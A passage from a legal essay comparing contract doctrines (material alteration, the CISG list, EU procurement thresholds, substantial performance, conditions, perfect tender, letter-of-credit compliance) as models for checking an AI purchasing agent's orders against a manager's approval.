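Other courts normally treat the clause as part of the contract. In *Kathenes v. Quick Chek*, a soda bottle's cap injured a woman's eye, and the bottler tried to recover its losses from the bottle's manufacturer. The manufacturer's form limited its liability to the contract price, and the court accepted the limit as reasonable. These courts can still refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, or that fails in its essential purpose. The New Hampshire Supreme Court found a failure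 of essential purpose in *Hydraform v. American Steel*. A steel supplier had promised to replace defective steel instead of paying for the buyer's losses, but the replacements also arrived late, so the remedy was inadequate.

The remaining courts look at the facts of each case. Surprise depends on what the party knew and what it should have known, given the parties' earlier dealings, the custom of the trade and how prominent the clause was. Hardship usually means a substantial financial burden. In *Horning v. Falconer Glass*, a buyer ordered glass by phone and received a form the next day with 16 terms on the back, one of which excluded consequential damages. The glass was defective, the replacement took five months, and the buyer lost $19,000. The court found no surprise but kept the clause out of the contract because of hardship. The seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer could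 face such losses and had tried to shift them to the buyer in small print.

Hardship is a troublesome test because almost any limit on liability hurts the buyer once something has gone wrong. Judge Posner objected in another case that hardship is "a consequence, not a criterion". The court in *Chateaugay* therefore narrowed the test, making the clause part of the contract unless the buyer proved unreasonable surprise, unconscionability or failure of essential purpose. A contractor whose bridge parts had arrived about a year late lost on this point because it offered no evidence of surprise.

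Marks prefers the case-by-case approach and illustrates it with a youth soccer league that orders 1,500 shirts for a tournament. The shirts arrive the Monday after the tournament, and the supplier's confirmation excludes lost profits. A court could reject the clause if this was the league's first order and it had explained why the date mattered. It could enforce the clause if the league had ordered many times on the same terms without complaint and had said nothing about the purpose. Under a fixed rule, these facts would not matter. Marks accepts that the case-by-case approach takes more work and is less predictable.

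The argument for flexibility is weaker for an automated check. In court, always treating a clause as material can let a buyer escape a term it knew about and arguably accepted. If the check merely pauses the order and shows the manager the clause, being too strict takes only a few seconds of the manager's time. A fixed rule for liability limits is therefore reasonable before purchase, especially if the agent has no record of earlier orders to help it judge whether a clause would be a surprise. The agent should also ask the manager when evidence is missing, because it can do so before it buys, while the court in *Chateaugay* had to rely on whatever evidence the parties brought.

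### A list of protected subjects

The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which governs many sales between businesses in different countries, has a simpler test. Article 19(2), as quoted by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, lets a reply with immaterial changes count as an acceptance unless the person who made the offer objects without undue delay. Article 19(3), reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 19 CISG*, then lists the subjects on which a change is "considered" material:

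- price and payment
- quality and quantity of the goods
- place and time of delivery
- the extent of one party's liability to the other
- the settlement of disputes.

The list is open-ended, because the article introduces it with "among other things", and some courts treat it as a presumption that trade custom or the parties' past practice can overcome. A program can still apply the list far more easily than a test of surprise, because it only has to identify the subject of each changed term and stop the order if that subject is on the list.

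Because the list is so simple, it treats some minor changes as material. Interest on late invoices is on the list because it is a payment term, although the UCC comments give customary interest as an example of a minor addition. The list also does not distinguish changes by size or direction, so delivery a day early and delivery a month late both count as changes to the time of delivery.

Under the UN rule, a material change generally turns the reply into a counter-offer, so at that point there is no contract. This is more severe than section 2-207 of the UCC, under which the extra term normally drops out and the rest of the deal survives. A check could use the UN list without voiding the whole order, by stopping the clause and leaving the rest intact.

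### Percentage limits for public contracts

Article 72 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) limits changes to public contracts after the award, to stop authorities from holding a competition for one contract and then turning it into another. A modification is *substantial* if it makes the contract materially different in character from the original. A change also counts as substantial if it would have attracted other bidders or let a different bid win, if it shifts the economic balance in the contractor's favour, if it considerably extends the contract's scope, or if it replaces the contractor outside certain permitted cases.

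Small changes get a numerical exemption. If V₀ is the contract's initial value, ΔV is the net value of all the changes so far, and T is the value at which the EU's procurement rules begin to apply, an authority may make the changes without a new competition when

ΔV < T and ΔV < p × V₀

Here p is 10% for goods and services and 15% for construction, and the changes may not alter the overall nature of the contract. Separate rules allow increases of up to 50% for certain necessary extra work and unforeseen circumstances. The article, headed *Modification of contracts during their term*, also permits changes of any value that the original documents clearly and precisely provided for, as long as they preserve the contract's overall nature.

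The 10% limit on a $1,180 order would be $118. One extra delivery charge of $70 would fall within it, but two would not, because the rule adds successive changes together. Adding them together is useful for checking agents, which can make many small changes that would each pass a separate test but together exceed the limit.

However, a percentage limit can't override what the person expressly ruled out. The manager set a maximum of $1,200, so a single $70 charge falls outside the approval even though it is below 10%. The exemption also measures only money. The sponsor's logo might add nothing to the printer's bill, but leaving it off could still ruin the programme for the sponsor.

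The check also needs to cover changes made without a formal amendment. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 7 December 2023* (2023) concerned changes to the deadlines in two Bulgarian municipalities' construction contracts. The court held that a substantial modification doesn't require a signed amendment, since other written evidence can show that both sides intended the change. An agent might similarly agree to a later delivery date by email without changing the order form. Under the directive's article on *Termination of contracts*, national law must allow an authority to end a contract that has undergone a substantial change requiring a new competition.

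### The printer's form under each test

None of these rules fits the manager's situation exactly. The order is not a cheque, and printing may be a service as well as a sale of goods. More importantly, the agent accepted the printer's form. If the agent had authority to accept it, or the printer could reasonably rely on the agent's apparent authority, the manager's organisation may have to honour the renewal even if the clause is material. Section 2-207 mainly protects people from terms that nobody on their side expressly accepted. It would apply more directly if the printer had emailed the form after the order and the agent had ignored it.

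The tests still help to decide whether the agent should have accepted the clause. Suppose the form also charges 1.5% a month on late payments, which is normal for the trade. Applied by analogy, the tests give these results:

| Test | Yearly renewal | Interest on late payment |
|---|---|---|
| UCC 3-407 and Restatement section 286 | Material, because it adds to what the customer owes | Material, unless the law would have added the same interest anyway |
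| UCC 2-207, between merchants | Probably material, because it turns a single order into a continuing one | Not material if customary |
| UN sales convention | Material, because it changes quantity, payment and delivery | Presumed material, because it concerns payment |
| EU directive | Substantial, because the second year alone adds about 100% to the value | Probably within the exemption, at $17.70 a month on a $1,180 bill |

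The renewal clause is the least certain case under section 2-207. It would hardly be a surprise if it appeared in bold on the first page and the organisation had renewed its programmes with this printer for several years. It probably would be a surprise on a first order, if it were in small print and the conference might not take place next year.

A check based on any of the four tests would therefore stop the renewal clause on the facts given, but the tests differ on the interest clause. The rules for signed writings and the UN list would stop it, so the manager would have to read a routine clause. The UCC's merchant rule would let it through, which would suit an organisation that pays its bills on time. If the manager were ordering as a consumer, section 2-207 would require express agreement to both clauses, however ordinary they were in the printing trade.

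## Work that falls short: the law of substantial performance

The missing logo, the wrong brand of paper and the wrong speaker's name are shortfalls in the work, so the dispute is over whether the customer still has to pay.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces with its comments, even a small defect is a breach once performance is due. Suppose a builder completes a $50,000 house to specification except for some kitchen fixtures, which would cost $100 to correct. The builder has broken the contract, but few people would think the owner should be able to keep the house without paying the rest of the price.

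*Substantial performance* is work that falls short of the contract only in minor ways. In a building contract, the builder can then claim the unpaid balance, and the owner can claim compensation for the defects. If the shortfall is material, the builder has no claim to the balance under the contract, although a court may make the owner pay for the benefit received, a remedy called restitution. Courts apply one test, with the same list of factors, to decide whether a failure is material and whether performance is substantial. Most of the cases below concern building work. Sales of goods and contracts with express conditions follow stricter rules.

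### A house with the wrong pipe

The best-known American case on the rule is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921). Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The contract required wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture", which meant pipe from one named company. The builder finished in June 1914 and Kent moved in. Nine months later, he learned that some of the pipe had come from other factories.

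By then most of the plumbing was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. Kent's architect ordered the builder to replace it anyway. The builder left the pipe where it was and asked for the certificate that would release the final payment. When the architect refused, the builder sued for the remaining $3,483.46, about 4.5% of the price.

Reading pipe differed from other brands only in the name stamped on it every six or seven feet. The trial judge excluded the builder's evidence of this and directed a verdict for Kent. New York's highest court decided for the builder by four votes to three.

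Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, accepted that the builder owed full performance and had not delivered it. But he held that Kent could refuse to pay only if using Reading pipe was a *condition* of payment, meaning something that had to happen before Kent had to pay. The contract did not specify what should happen if the builder used another make, so the court had to decide what the parties had probably intended. Cardozo presumed that they had intended something reasonable, and reasonable people would not agree that the builder should lose the final payment for mistakenly using an equivalent pipe.

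Much depended on the type of contract. People expect less variation in ordinary goods than in a mansion, and a buyer can return defective goods but not pipe that is inside a wall. The same substitution might matter in a work of art but not in something purely useful. Cardozo would have courts weigh the purpose of the requirement, the client's wishes, the reason for the departure and the harshness of insisting on exact compliance. Under his approach, a builder has no general right to install whatever seems "just as good", a change that defeats the contract's purpose is never acceptable, and a builder who deliberately departs from the contract can expect no leniency.

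Judge McLaughlin, writing for the dissenters, thought the builder was so careless that its failure amounted to an intentional one. The house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. When the first 1,000 feet arrived, the builder's superintendent reminded the plumbing foreman of the specification, and they confirmed that it was Reading pipe. The foreman then ordered more pipe by length without naming a maker. The plumbers later uncovered about 900 feet in the basement, cellar and attic, and only 70 feet of it was Reading pipe. McLaughlin estimated that about two-fifths of the pipe in the house met the contract.

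The judges described the inspections differently. Cardozo wrote that even Kent's architect, who inspected the pipe when it arrived, did not notice the discrepancy. McLaughlin wrote that, as far as the evidence showed, nobody examined any pipe after the first delivery until the house was complete.

McLaughlin also thought that Kent's reason for wanting Reading pipe was irrelevant, even if it was "a mere whim". He quoted an earlier judgment, which said that if an owner orders a plain Doric column, the builder can't substitute a Corinthian one, even though it is more elegant and costs more.

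Both judges accepted that Kent was free to choose his pipe, but they disagreed about what he had to do to protect that choice. McLaughlin thought it was enough to name the maker in the contract, while Cardozo required clear words making payment depend on the use of that maker's pipe. A client without a lawyer might reasonably think that naming a brand is clear enough. But under McLaughlin's rule, almost any owner who searched a finished house carefully enough could find a reason to withhold the last payment.

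Kent's contract also required the builder to replace defective work, and he asked the court to rehear the case. The New York Court of Appeals refused in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921). It had not overlooked the replacement clause, which it treated like the pipe clause. When a defect is "trivial and innocent", the owner can recover only damages for the builder's failure to replace it.

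### Lost value or the cost of replacement

Kent's compensation depended on how the court measured his loss. The usual measure is the cost of fixing the work, which would have been very large because it required demolition. Cardozo instead used the difference in value between the house as built and the house as promised. Since the pipe was equivalent, this came to little or nothing.

He justified this with the example of a contract that calls for foundations of Vermont granite. A subcontractor mistakenly builds part of them from New Hampshire granite of the same quality. Rebuilding them would be very expensive and give the owner nothing of practical value. So the owner can normally claim the cost of completing the work as agreed, but not when that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

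English law takes a similar position. Estates Gazette's *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth and another* describes a garden swimming pool that was shallower than the contract required. The owner could still dive into it, and the fault did not reduce the property's value. The Court of Appeal awarded the estimated cost of correcting the depth, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision.

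The difference-in-value measure prevents a client from using a harmless mistake to extract a large sum. But it gives little to someone who wanted a feature for reasons that don't affect its market value. If Kent had cared about Reading pipe because his family owned the factory, he would have received neither the pipe nor any real compensation.

Reprinting the manager's 500 booklets to replace brand B paper with identical brand A paper would be wasteful, and the difference in value is probably zero. Reprinting them before the conference to add the logo would cost about the same, but it would give the sponsor the publicity the manager ordered. The cost of reprinting is therefore a much more reasonable measure for the logo than for the paper.

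### The five factors in section 241

Section 241 of the Restatement turned this kind of weighing into a list of five factors. They are "circumstances", not rules, and none is decisive.

The first factor is how much the injured party will lose of the benefit they reasonably expected. Under comment b, defects that affect a building's structural soundness usually weigh heavily. The cost of repair can be a poor measure of the loss. In one illustration, a party promises to pave a street but fails to do it. The owner of a lot on the street could have the stretch outside the lot paved for $500, but the failure is material because the rest of the street would still be unpaved and the owner would lack the expected access.

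The second factor is how well money can compensate for the lost benefit. According to comment c, compensation is less adequate when the injured party would struggle to prove the size of the loss. The manager could easily find out what brand B paper is worth. It would be much harder to prove how much of the sponsor's goodwill was lost because the logo was missing, so this factor makes the missing logo look more serious than the wrong paper.

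The third factor is *forfeiture*, the loss that the party at fault will suffer by going unpaid after doing the work or preparing for it. Under comment d, a failure is less likely to be material if it comes late in the job, because more of the work is then at stake. Forfeiture also depends on whether the party at fault can recover anything. A builder can't take back a house on someone else's land, but a seller can usually resell rejected goods. In another illustration, a seller has 300 crates of onions ready but can load only 240 on the one available ship, and the buyer can refuse them all. Comment d treats forfeiture as worse when a seller has made the goods specially for the buyer. A printer who made programmes for a particular conference would lose almost everything, because nobody else would buy them.

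The fourth is the likelihood that the party at fault will fix the failure. Comment e treats the right to withhold payment as a form of security, which matters less if the injured party is already well protected. Reasonable assurances from the party at fault therefore count against finding the failure material, while previous defaults, or signs that the party can't afford the repair, count in favour of it.

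The last factor is whether the party at fault acted in good faith and dealt fairly. Courts have often asked instead whether the failure was "wilful", a term comment f describes as less precise. Whether the failure was an honest mistake or deliberate does not by itself decide whether it is material.

Illustration 6, a version of Kent's case with a price of $75,000 and $10,000 unpaid, shows how the factors combine. A subcontractor mistakenly installs pipe identical in quality to the Reading pipe, and nobody notices until the house is complete. The failure isn't material, because the owner loses little, the builder would forfeit a lot, and the mistake was innocent. The adequacy of compensation isn't among the reasons, and it would be hard to rely on, because an owner who had a personal reason for wanting Reading pipe would receive almost nothing for its absence.

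Illustration 7 concerns the good-faith factor. A builder completes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a cover over a compressor. Another builder could build the cover for $300. The owner withholds the remaining $40,000. The refusal is deliberate but not material, because the owner loses very little, $300 would fully compensate for the loss, and the builder would otherwise forfeit more than 130 times that amount. The owner must pay the $40,000, less damages for the missing cover.

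The Restatement is more lenient than Cardozo's opinion, in which a "willful transgressor" must accept the penalty. Read literally, Cardozo's rule would cost the supermarket builder $40,000. The Restatement's approach is better because the owner's loss is the same whether the builder forgot the cover or refused to build it. Bad faith can still matter in a closer case, especially if it suggests that the builder won't do the rest of the work properly.

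### Whether a percentage could decide

Weighing five factors takes time, and two judges may weigh them differently. A much simpler test would divide the cost of the defects by the price and treat anything above a fixed percentage as material. Some American courts have partly reasoned this way, according to Page, whose treatise includes the excavation job and the house in the table below.

| Contract | Cost of the shortfall | Price | Share of price | Result |
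|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket (illustration 7) | $300 | $250,000 | 0.1% | Not material |
| *Pearson v Wynn* (New Zealand, 1986) | $9,500 to $10,000 | $159,000 | 6% | Buyer could cancel |
| *Hoenig v Isaacs* (England, 1952) | £55 | £750 | 7% | Substantial performance |
| Excavation job | $600 | $3,500 | 17% | Not substantial |
| *Bolton v Mahadeva* (England, 1972) | £174 | £560 | 31% | Not substantial |
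| House with omissions | Over $2,000 | About $4,000 | Over 50% | Not substantial |

In *Hoenig*, a decorator furnished and decorated a flat, but a bookcase and a wardrobe were faulty. The client refused to pay the last £350. The Court of Appeal held that he owed it, less the £55 needed to fix the furniture. Lord Justice Denning explained that a client can refuse the price only if the breach goes "to the root of the contract", as it would if a contractor abandoned the job half done. Lord Justice Somervell considered the case close to the borderline. That is surprising, because the repairs cost only about 7% of the contract price, and it suggests that a slightly worse fault might have changed the result.

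*Bolton* concerned a central heating system that left the house too cold and gave off fumes. The installer refused to fix it. The trial judge allowed him the price less the £174 cost of repairs, but the Court of Appeal awarded him nothing. Lord Justice Sachs relied on both the system's "general ineffectiveness" for its main purpose and the amount of shoddy work. If the £174 had been for repainting scratched radiators in a warm house, the installer might well have recovered the price less that amount.

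Purpose and inconvenience also explain the decision in *Pearson*. The seller of horticultural land had wrongly told the buyer that it was fully irrigated. The judge held that the cost of completing the irrigation was not substantial in itself, but that the inconvenience of the work justified cancelling the sale. A buyer who expected to start growing crops would instead have had to organise a construction project. The seller also had less to lose than a builder, because a seller keeps the land when a sale is cancelled.

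These cases alone do not rule out a percentage threshold. Without *Pearson*, any threshold between about 8% and 17% would sort the cases in the table correctly. *Pearson* is an imperfect counterexample because it involved a false statement before a sale and a New Zealand statute on cancellation. A handful of well-known cases can't show how often a 10% rule would give the wrong result.

The better argument against a percentage is that there is often more than one figure to divide by the price. The shortfall in Kent's house was close to 0% measured by lost value, but about 60% of the pipe was wrong measured by length, on McLaughlin's estimate. The cost of replacement would have given a third, large figure. Someone has to decide which of these represents the client's loss, and that decision requires most of the judgment that the percentage was meant to avoid. Comment b says that the ratio of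 loss to price may be significant, but rejects any "simple rule" based on it.

A fixed line would also raise the stakes of small disagreements about cost. Under a 10% rule, the installer in *Bolton* would have received £505 if the defects cost £55 to fix, but nothing if they cost £57, so both sides would have had a strong reason to pay experts to argue over that £2. Weighing the factors can also produce an all-or-nothing result, and the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, criticised *Bolton* for this in 1983. It thought a client who receives a benefit should pay for it unless the contract says otherwise, although one commissioner dissented.

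Even a percentage that the parties write into their contract may not settle whether a breach is material. In *Mears v Costplan* (2019), Mears had agreed to lease student accommodation that a developer was building. The agreement treated a reduction of more than 3% in a room's size as material. According to DWF's *Mears Limited v Costplan Services South East Limited and Others 2019*, the trial judge found that 56 rooms were outside the tolerance but would not declare that this entitled Mears to end the agreement.

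The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge. Fenwick Elliott's *Mears Ltd v Costplan Services (South East) Ltd & Ors* explains that the clause made the reduction in size material, not the resulting breach. A room more than 3% too small was automatically a breach, but according to Building Law Monthly's *Material variation, material breach and practical completion*, whether Mears could end the agreement depended on all the facts. The percentage therefore worked well for identifying a departure but did not determine its consequences. A contract could use a percentage for both, but it would have to do so explicitly.

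### The complaint that the factors give no guidance

*Bruner & O'Connor on Construction Law* argues that section 241 "offers little practical help" and compares it to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about hardcore pornography, "I know it when I see it." It also quotes Eric Andersen, a law professor, who called the factors "a list of ingredients rather than a recipe" because the Restatement doesn't explain how much weight to give each one.

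Bruner and O'Connor report that many judges quote the factors and then leave the question to the jury with little analysis. In 2004 the Texas Supreme Court upheld a finding of material breach after the jury was asked only whether the subcontractor had failed to comply with its contract. A jury asked the same question about the $300 compressor cover would also have to answer yes.

As a good example of the factors in use, Faegre Drinker's chapter gives *L.L. Lewis Construction v. Adrian*, a 2004 case from Missouri about a home renovation:

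- The owners had wanted their "dream home" but got one that was structurally unsound.
- Money could not fully compensate them, because the only adequate repair for the sagging floors was to tear them out.
- They had already made progress payments, which reduced what the contractor stood to lose.
- The contractor had ignored their requests to fix the problems.
- The court also found a lack of good faith.

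The case shows that judges can apply the factors to real evidence. But all five factors supported the same conclusion, so the court did not have to decide what to do when they conflict, which is the question on which the critics most want guidance.

Bruner and O'Connor propose seven guideposts instead. For example, a breach is not material if money can remedy it and there is no good reason to worry about the rest of the job, or if repairing it would be wasteful. The guideposts are more specific than the section 241 factors, but at least one is circular because it rules out a material breach if there has been substantial performance, which courts decide by applying those factors. The guideposts also focus on whether to end a contract partway through, so they are less useful when the work is finished and only the final payment is in dispute.

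Cardozo anticipated this complaint. He conceded that a stricter standard would be more certain and consistent, but thought fairness mattered more. If every defect defeated the claim for payment, Kent could keep $3,483.46 because some of the pipe was the wrong brand. But a rule that excused any defect worth less than 5% of the price would be too lenient. On a $77,000 house, it could excuse the omission of the only staircase if that was worth less than $3,850.

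That is a good reason to reject a fixed rule, but it does not answer Andersen's point about weight. A court can use the factors to decide which facts to collect and to settle easy cases such as the supermarket and the Missouri renovation. In a case as close as *Hoenig*, a lawyer who knows all five factors may still not be able to predict the result. Parties who want more certainty can define material breach in the contract. According to Faegre Drinker's chapter, few do this in enough detail, because people making a deal are thinking about performance.

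### The cost of wrongly rejecting the work

A client usually has to decide whether a breach is material long before any judge does. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (1957) shows what can happen if the client gets it wrong. Herbert Harrison's dry-cleaning business rented a large neon sign from Walker for 36 months at $148.50 a month, with cleaning and repairs included. Shortly after Walker installed it in July 1953, someone hit the sign's clock with a tomato. Harrison also complained of rust, cobwebs and children's writing on the sign. He phoned Walker repeatedly but got no service.

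In October Harrison sent a telegram saying that the contract was over and he would make no more payments. Walker replied that he had not specified what was wrong and warned that it would enforce the contract. About a week after the telegram, Walker sent a crew to deal with the sign. Harrison still didn't pay, so Walker sued for all 35 remaining instalments, totalling $5,197.50, under a clause that made the whole balance due if the customer defaulted.

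The court considered a similar list of factors from the first Restatement and agreed with the trial judge that the delay was irritating but not material. Harrison could reach the cobwebs and rust himself, so the tomato was the main remaining complaint. Because he had no valid reason to end the contract, his refusal to pay was itself a material breach, and he owed the full balance. The court warned that deciding for oneself that a breach is material is "fraught with peril", since a court may later disagree.

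Harrison would have risked far less by continuing to pay and claiming damages for the poor maintenance. At worst, he would have paid full rent for a dirty sign for a few months, and he could still have tried to recover some of the rent.

The manager faces a similar choice if the missing logo is a breach but perhaps not a material one. Refusing to pay anything risks a claim for the $1,180 and possibly the printer's legal costs. Paying under protest and asking for a deduction or a corrected print run is safer. An automated check that cancels the order whenever it labels a departure material carries the same risk, because the manager's organisation could then be the party in breach.

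## Legal rules that allow little or no departure

Harrison lost because he guessed wrong about whether a court would call the breach material. A client can avoid having to guess by writing a stricter rule into the contract, and Cardozo accepted in Kent's case that parties may do this. The law also applies strict standards to sales of goods and to banks that pay against documents, even if the parties didn't ask for those standards.

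### Conditions of payment

Under the Restatement, a *condition* is an event that is not certain to occur but must occur before a party's duty becomes due. In one illustration, reproduced in Open Casebook, a cargo owner agrees to pay for transport on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship brings the cargo to Portsmouth but stops at another port on the way, so the cargo owner owes nothing.

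A clause can be a promise, a condition, or both. If the clause was only a promise to sail directly, the cargo owner could claim damages for the stop but would still have to pay, unless the breach was material. If it was only a condition, the stop would release the cargo owner from paying but give no claim for damages, because the shipowner never promised to avoid other ports.

| The direct voyage is | Does the cargo owner have to pay? | Can the cargo owner claim damages? |
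|---|---|---|
| A promise only | Yes, unless the breach is material | Yes |
| A condition only | No | No |
| Both | No | Yes |

The cargo owner is legally protected even if they learn about the stop only after refusing to pay. The rule depends only on whether the ship sailed directly, so nobody has to judge how much the detour mattered.

To tell a condition from a promise, courts look for phrases such as "on condition that", "provided that" and "if", but no particular phrase is essential, and the parties' purpose carries great weight. If the wording is doubtful and the event is within the control of the person who would lose out if it were a condition, courts normally treat the requirement as a promise. For example, "selection to be made by buyer before September 1" obliges the buyer to choose in time, but a late choice releases the seller only if the delay is material. This preference makes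 people less likely to lose pay for finished work because of an unclear phrase.

Clear wording removes that protection. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), two firms agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" one of them delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by a deadline. On the last day, that firm's lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had agreed, but the written consent arrived 23 days late. A jury found substantial performance and awarded $1.2 million, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim. The court had no hardship to relieve, because the firm had neither conferred a benefit on the other side nor suffered a forfeiture.

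Section 229 of the Restatement allows a court to excuse a condition that would cause a disproportionate forfeiture, unless the condition was a material part of the exchange. One illustration changes Kent's contract to make each payment expressly conditional on using only Reading pipe. A court may still order the owner to pay, less any damages, because the brand matters so little compared with the $10,000 the builder would lose. A court may also excuse repairs that finish one day late. But it will not excuse someone who tries to use a five-year option to buy land one day after it expires, because that would give them a longer option than the parties agreed to.

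The manager's order for programmes "with the sponsor's logo on the cover" reads like a promise. "Payment is due only if the sponsor's logo appears on the cover" would be a condition. An approval record could similarly mark the requirements that allow no tolerance, so a checker would not have to guess which ones do. The manager would need to be selective, because marking every detail would bring back the problems of exact matching.

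### Goods that fail "in any respect"

The *perfect tender rule* in section 2-601 of the UCC lets a buyer reject goods if they or their delivery fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract. The buyer may reject everything, accept everything, or keep some commercial units and reject the rest. Kent had to pay for a house with the wrong pipe, but if the printing order counts as a sale of goods, the manager could in principle reject all 500 programmes over the brand of paper.

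The Restatement attributes the difference to resale, which is possible for most goods but not for a finished house. That is a poor reason to be strict about programmes made for one conference, but Section 2-601 has no exception for goods made to order.

Other sections soften the rule considerably:

- The buyer must reject the goods within a reasonable time and notify the seller (2-602).
- A buyer who doesn't mention a defect that a reasonable inspection would reveal may lose the right to rely on it, if the seller could have fixed it (2-605).
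- After accepting the goods, the buyer can generally return them only if the defect substantially impairs their value to that buyer (2-608).
- In a contract for several separate deliveries, the buyer can reject one delivery only if the defect substantially impairs its value (2-612).
- A seller's mistake in arranging transport justifies rejection only if it causes material delay or loss (2-504).

The seller also often has a right to cure the defect (2-508), and the UCC's duty of good faith limits a buyer's ability to use a trivial fault to escape a bad bargain. Trade custom helps define what the contract requires, so a customary variation may not be a defect.

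The reason for the perfect tender rule often applies better to an AI agent's unfinished work than to the programmes. If a user rejects a draft report, the agent can usually produce another quickly, and nobody loses months of labour. A strict check is therefore easy to justify before the user accepts the work. It is more costly once the agent has bought non-refundable flights or sent a file to the printer.

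### Documents under a letter of credit

A *letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents, so the seller can rely on the bank's promise instead of the buyer's. The documents often include an invoice and a *bill of lading*, the carrier's document showing what it loaded onto the ship. Most letters of credit adopt rules published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under the current edition, *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600, banks deal with documents, not the goods.

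Under Article 14(d), data in a document "need not be identical to, but must not conflict with" data in the same document, the other required documents or the letter of credit. The bank reads the data in context, including standard banking practice.

ICC's *Technical Advisory Briefing No. 12* (2024) gives the example of a letter of credit for 750 green hats that allows partial shipments. The invoice lists "500 green hats", the certificate of origin lists "green hats", and the bill of lading lists only "hats". These descriptions differ but don't conflict. "Red hats" on the bill of lading would conflict, and so would "499 green hats" on the certificate. A document can be less specific than the others, but it can't contradict them. The invoice has to meet a higher standard, because its description of the goods must correspond with the one in the letter of credit.

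Under the previous edition, banks were to look for documents that were "inconsistent with one another". According to the briefing, banks often used this wording to object to simple typing and grammatical errors, so the drafters chose the narrower term "conflict".

UCP 600 also allows an amount, quantity or unit price to vary by up to 10% either way if the credit describes it with "about" or "approximately". Without those words, the quantity may still vary by up to 5% either way, provided that the seller doesn't claim more than the credit's total amount. This doesn't apply if the credit states the quantity as a number of packing units or individual items. A seller could therefore ship between 950 and 1,050 tonnes of a chemical under a credit for 1,000 tonnes, but a credit for 500 programmes would require exactly 500.

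### Typing errors and names

A typing error is harmless if it doesn't affect the meaning, according to the ICC practice text quoted in ICC's *Set of Guidance Papers on Recommended Principles and Usages around UCP 600*. "Mashine" is acceptable for "machine", but "model 123" conflicts with "model 321". An ICC expert decision treated "Industrial Parl" as an obvious mistake for "Industrial Park", because no address would read that way. "Chai" instead of "Chan" could justify rejection, because a person called Chai might exist at the same address. Both errors changed one letter, but they differed in whether the wrong version could plausibly refer to something else.

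Whether an error justifies rejection also depends on the document's function. In one opinion summarised in the guidance papers, a container number on an invoice had one wrong digit, but the credit didn't require the number, so the error was harmless. In another, a notice to an insurance company gave the wrong invoice amount. This was also an obvious typing error, but it justified rejection because the insurer needed the correct amount.

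Courts have disagreed about how strict to be with names. In *Voest-Alpine Trading USA Corp. v. Bank of China* (2000), heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the seller had agreed to supply 1,000 metric tons of styrene monomer, a chemical, for $1.2 million. The market price fell before shipment, and the seller refused to give the buyer a discount. The Bank of China then objected to the seller's documents. The letter of credit named the seller as "Voest-Alpine USA Trading", but the documents said "Voest-Alpine Trading USA". Some documents also misspelt the port of Zhangjiagang.

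The judge rejected a rule that the documents must be a mirror image of the letter of credit, because it would let the bank ignore common sense. She also rejected a test of whether an error could harm the bank or the buyer, because the bank would have to investigate risks beyond the documents. She instead asked whether the documents as a whole obviously related to the same transaction. They did, since the addresses matched and China had no port with either misspelt name.

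That test works well for misspelt names, but it can't be the only one. A certificate for red hats might obviously relate to an order for green hats and still reveal a serious mistake. The ruling on the errors wasn't essential to the result, because the bank had already lost the right to object by failing to refuse clearly in time. A federal appeals court affirmed the judgment in 2002.

The English High Court ruled for the bank in *Bulgrains & Co Ltd v Shinhan Bank* (2013). The seller's name had an ampersand in its documents but not in the letter of credit. Mondaq's *Letters of credit strict compliance and the use of banking shorthand* reports that the seller called this difference immaterial. The seller's side also argued that the banks' messaging system couldn't carry an ampersand. According to Mills & Reeve, a law firm, the court held that in that case the seller should have used the word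 "and". The bank had also objected to the description of the goods.

It is hard to see why an ampersand should matter more than the order of the words in a company's name. The newer "conflict" wording did not guarantee a more lenient result, since the English case applied it and the Texas case applied the older rules.

In a New York case described in ICC's *2000 Case Summaries* (2000), a buyer asked its bank for a letter of credit in favour of Sung Jun Electronics, but the bank typed "Sung Jin". The seller presented documents with its real name, and the bank refused to pay. The court sided with the bank, reasoning that the seller should have checked the credit before relying on it. The commentary published with the summary criticises this as pettiness. If the other details all identified the same seller, the commentary has the better argument. A field-by-field check of an agent's output would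 make the same mistake as the bank if it treated a misspelt approval record as correct.

Ambiguity is treated differently from a clear mistake. ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), a proposed revision of the practice text for document checkers, places the risk of an ambiguous credit on the bank that issues it. The Sung Jin credit had only one spelling, so it was not ambiguous.

### Why banks compare documents on their face

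Bank staff may check documents for goods as different as hats and chemicals. They never see the goods and can't be expected to know which differences matter in every trade. FreightWaves' *Shippers' Law* quotes a federal appeals court's explanation that strictness lets banks "dealing only in documents" act quickly. Strictness also protects the bank, which wants its customer to reimburse it without arguing about whether nearly matching documents were good enough.

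A bank's examination of documents under a letter of credit is the legal process most similar to an automated document check. Both compare text with a fixed record, usually without seeing the goods or knowing why the person wanted them. Under UCP 600, a bank has at most five banking days to decide. If it refuses, it must list every discrepancy it relies on for its refusal in a single notice, and it may ask the buyer to waive them. An automated check could also list the conflicts it finds and ask the user about them. The bank ignores any condition for which the credit doesn't specify a document. An automated check that has no evidence about a requirement should instead report that the requirement couldn't be checked, because silently ignoring it could mislead the user.

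The parties can change how strict the bank must be. New York law requires a bank to pay when a presentation "appears on its face strictly to comply", but in the New York case *Ladenburg Thalmann & Co. Inc. v Signature Bank*, the bank's customer had authorised it to accept substantial compliance under certain conditions. In a dispute in the ICC guidance papers, an amendment tightened the standard for some documents by prohibiting any typing error in them. The experts upheld the bank's refusal over errors that might otherwise have been harmless.

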